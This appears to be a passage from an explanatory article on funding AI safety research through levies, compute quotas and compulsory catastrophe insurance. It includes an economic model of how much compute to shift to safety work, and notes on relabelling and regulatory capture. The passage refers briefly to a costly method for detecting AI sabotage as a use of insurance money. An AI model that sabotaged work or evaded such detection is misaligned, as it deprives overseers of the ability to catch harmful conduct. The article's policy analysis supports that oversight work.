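Trout argues that this would work best with a single specialised insurer covering a few large developers against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned jointly by its customers. The law would forbid a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires developers to have this cover.

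A single insurer would also have more reason to fund research than several competing ones. The method for detecting sabotage described earlier costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. If those benefits came from lower accident claims, a mutual covering all five developers would save $20 million and pay for the method, while an insurer covering only one would save less than the method costs and wouldn't pay for it.

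American car insurers already do something like this by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes the results. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier, and just three of the first 11 luxury cars did well. Carmakers then redesigned their vehicles to pass it.

Car insurers, however, have millions of claims to learn from, while an insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost none. Its liability would also stop at the policy's limit, so it would have too little reason to study the worst dangers, as would a developer without enough money to pay for a disaster.

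Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else will pay for their mistakes. Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers failed to prevent this, or charged too little to win customers from rivals. A monopoly wouldn't need to undercut anyone, but the owners of a mutual would be the developers it was supposed to discipline, and they might all prefer lenient inspections.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses the research | Who does the work | How someone checks |
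|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Companies, by compute or revenue | A public body | Universities, nonprofits or government scientists | Tax audits |
| Share of research budget | The company | The company | Mostly its own staff | Audits of accounts and project labels |
| Share of compute | The company | The company, unless it donates the compute | Its own staff or nonprofits | Auditors inside the company, plus publication |
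| Compulsory insurance | The company, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer's staff or contractors | Proof of cover, and inspections by the insurer |

### Which compute should go to safety?

If a company has to use more of its chips for safety research, it has to use fewer for something else. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to work out which other use should be cut. The model covers one laboratory over a period that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The laboratory uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

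Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers gives them less service but does not change when new abilities arrive. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but the laboratory also spends longer working with each dangerous model, and customers wait longer for better ones. The model used for this comparison has no prices, so "paying" here means giving up compute or services, and the comparison does not show who bears the cost in money.

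Halving the compute a laboratory uses for capability research still leaves the pace of progress at about 71%, because the pace depends on the square root of that compute. The laboratory's total compute also doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory does its later work with more chips. As a result, halving the research share delays the end of the period by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if total compute stayed fixed.

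Safety research has diminishing returns too. Half of what the laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share from 5% to 20% therefore makes learning only 50% faster. What researchers learn reduces every later danger by the same proportion.

In the baseline, Gan lets the regulator take 11.5% of the value that customers would have received during the 18 months. If safety research gets this compute at a steady rate, its share rises to about 15% and the customers' share falls to 35%. The probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

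Doing the safety work early is better still. The best schedule puts more than a third of all compute into safety research at first and returns to 5% about halfway through the growth in capability. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a more optimistic version. What is learned early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less because the early models are weaker and there are fewer chips to give up. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves either result by less than one percentage point.

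Whether the safety compute should come from customers or capability research depends mainly on whether the laboratory can use its research chips to serve customers once the period ends. If it can use all of them immediately, the customers' share of compute jumps from 45% to 95%. Each month of delay then keeps a lot of compute from customers, so it is better to take the safety compute from them and finish on time. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customers' share stays at 45% and they lose much less from delay, so capability research should give up some compute too. In the baseline, the answer changes when the customers' share after the period ends is 63.5%.

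Anthropic's accounts point towards cutting capability research. Gan calculates that if this research takes more than 64% of a laboratory's compute, it should give up some of that compute even if customers could use every chip the research later frees. Taking one percentage point of the laboratory's compute from research slows progress by about 1% when research has a 50% share, but by only 0.7% when it has a 73% share. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026, so at least 62% and then 73% went to other things.

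Those other uses include serving free users, the company's internal use and some safety work, so the research share could still be below 64%. The figures also change quickly. Gan cites estimates that research took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but half in 2025. A law that always took safety compute from the same part of a company's compute would soon be wrong for some company.

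The model's inputs are unmeasured judgements about a scenario. The AI Futures Project gave the 75% figure "for the sake of example" and guessed that strict limits on risk would reduce it to 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would have the same effect and worked out from this how productive safety research must be. The results depend heavily on that assumption. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as this implies and the dangers are the same, a steady safety share of 14.5% lowers the probability of catastrophe only from about 98% to 97%. The model also leaves out how rivals would respond. It is more useful for seeing what the choice depends on than for predicting how many catastrophes a quota would prevent.

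### Relabelling

A company that has to spend more on safety can label more of its existing research as safety research, which is cheaper than doing more. A similar problem arose in China, which gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a certain share of sales. Some companies responded by booking ordinary expenses as research. The economist Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that relabelling made up about 24% of the research spending these firms reported.

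AI companies could label capability research as safety research without lying, because the two overlap so much. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and thinks regulators would struggle to classify it because the companies know much more about it.

Gan's square-root rule gives a rough estimate of how much relabelling could speed up capability research under the AI Futures Project's compute shares. Cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 5% would slow it to about 32% of full speed. The group assumes that honest safety work would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which would raise the pace to about 45%. If a company secretly used the entire 25% of compute set aside for safety on capability research, the pace would be about 77%.

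Existing records couldn't settle an argument about how much of a company's research goes to safety. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its 6% figure for safety relies on labels that staff applied as best they could for one week. Counting published papers wouldn't settle the argument either, according to one commenter on the LessWrong post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, because laboratories publish little of the work that improves their best models.

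The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would have to share the results with its competitors, so it would gain no lead from them. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding whether it was safety research.

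This removes only part of the incentive. Under a quota, the company has to use the compute for some published research. Suppose a capability project would add $20 million to its profits even after rivals copied it, and a safety project would add $5 million. The company will still prefer the capability project unless its rivals' gains cost it more than $15 million. It could also meet the quota by publishing a lot of safety work that no one needs.

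Publication would also make some good research harder. Companies might keep their newest code out of safety experiments for fear of giving it away, and the findings would apply less well to the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project proposes letting researchers ask auditors for permission to keep more secret, but that would require some of the judgements that publication was meant to avoid. Its alternative is to have auditors estimate how much each company's safety work improves its capabilities, and to adjust the quota to match.

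A levy avoids most of this problem. The company pays the same amount whatever it calls its research, so it gains nothing by relabelling it. The public body that distributes the money still has to decide which projects are about safety, and applicants will overstate how relevant their work is. But a university without a frontier model has less to gain from presenting capability research as safety research.

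### When a regulator lives on the industry's money

The United States has funded drug regulation partly through company fees for more than 30 years. In the late 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took more than two years on average to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The money paid for more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs.

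Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. This gives companies some influence over what the agency does. For the first ten years, for example, the FDA couldn't use the fees to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale.

The deadlines may have led to worse decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. The numbers were small, though, and the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28. The FDA disputed the data. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

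Patients also gained from the faster reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The fees may therefore have done more good than harm. The evidence of harm also concerns the deadlines that came with the fees, and doesn't show that reviewers favoured companies because the companies paid.

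A regulator funded by an AI levy would also have a financial reason to hesitate before halting dangerous training. Suppose it received $200 million a year from a tax on compute and then discovered a danger serious enough to halt half of all training. If training made up most of the taxed compute, the order could cost the regulator nearly half its budget.

A government can break this link by paying the levy into its general funds and setting the agency's budget separately, for several years at a time. The agency would then depend on politicians, who can be unreliable too, as the proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation show. A reserve fund large enough to cover a year or two without income would help with both problems.

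### What inspectors would still have to do

A levy would require less inspection than the other schemes. Tax officials would have to count a company's chips and check how long it used them, but they wouldn't have to read its research. Someone who shares McGinnis's doubts about regulating AI could therefore consistently support a levy. But a company that paid the levy could still train whatever it liked, and researchers funded by the levy would still need the company's permission to study an unreleased model. Faivre and Cen say that taxes should complement other rules, not replace them.

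Compute shares would require much more inspection. Auditors would need permanent access, at least as extensive as METR had at Anthropic. A rule that leaves only 5% of compute for capability research also restricts research, even though it looks like a funding scheme. Anyone who opposes oversight because officials can't understand the work should be just as worried about having them classify it.

The AI Futures Project doesn't see compute shares as a substitute for oversight either. It calls them an imperfect proxy for risk and would prefer a legal limit on the risk itself, with outside assessors judging whether each company stays below it. The shares are easier to check and would treat all companies alike, which makes them harder for a hostile government to abuse.

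Insurance moves some of the inspection to a private body. The owners of American nuclear plants insure each other through a mutual, which considers safety ratings from the industry's own inspection body when it sets premiums. The government still keeps its own inspectors at every plant. Insurance and rules set in advance have coexisted in the nuclear industry for decades, although one objection to compulsory AI insurance that Trout lists is that it could crowd out such rules.

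Gan points out that the September accord between the White House and six companies sets no amount of compute for safety research. The companies could still ask the auditors they have promised to hire to report how each company divides its compute, a check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment. Legislators would then learn whether the companies' records are good enough to support a quota before they pass a law requiring one.
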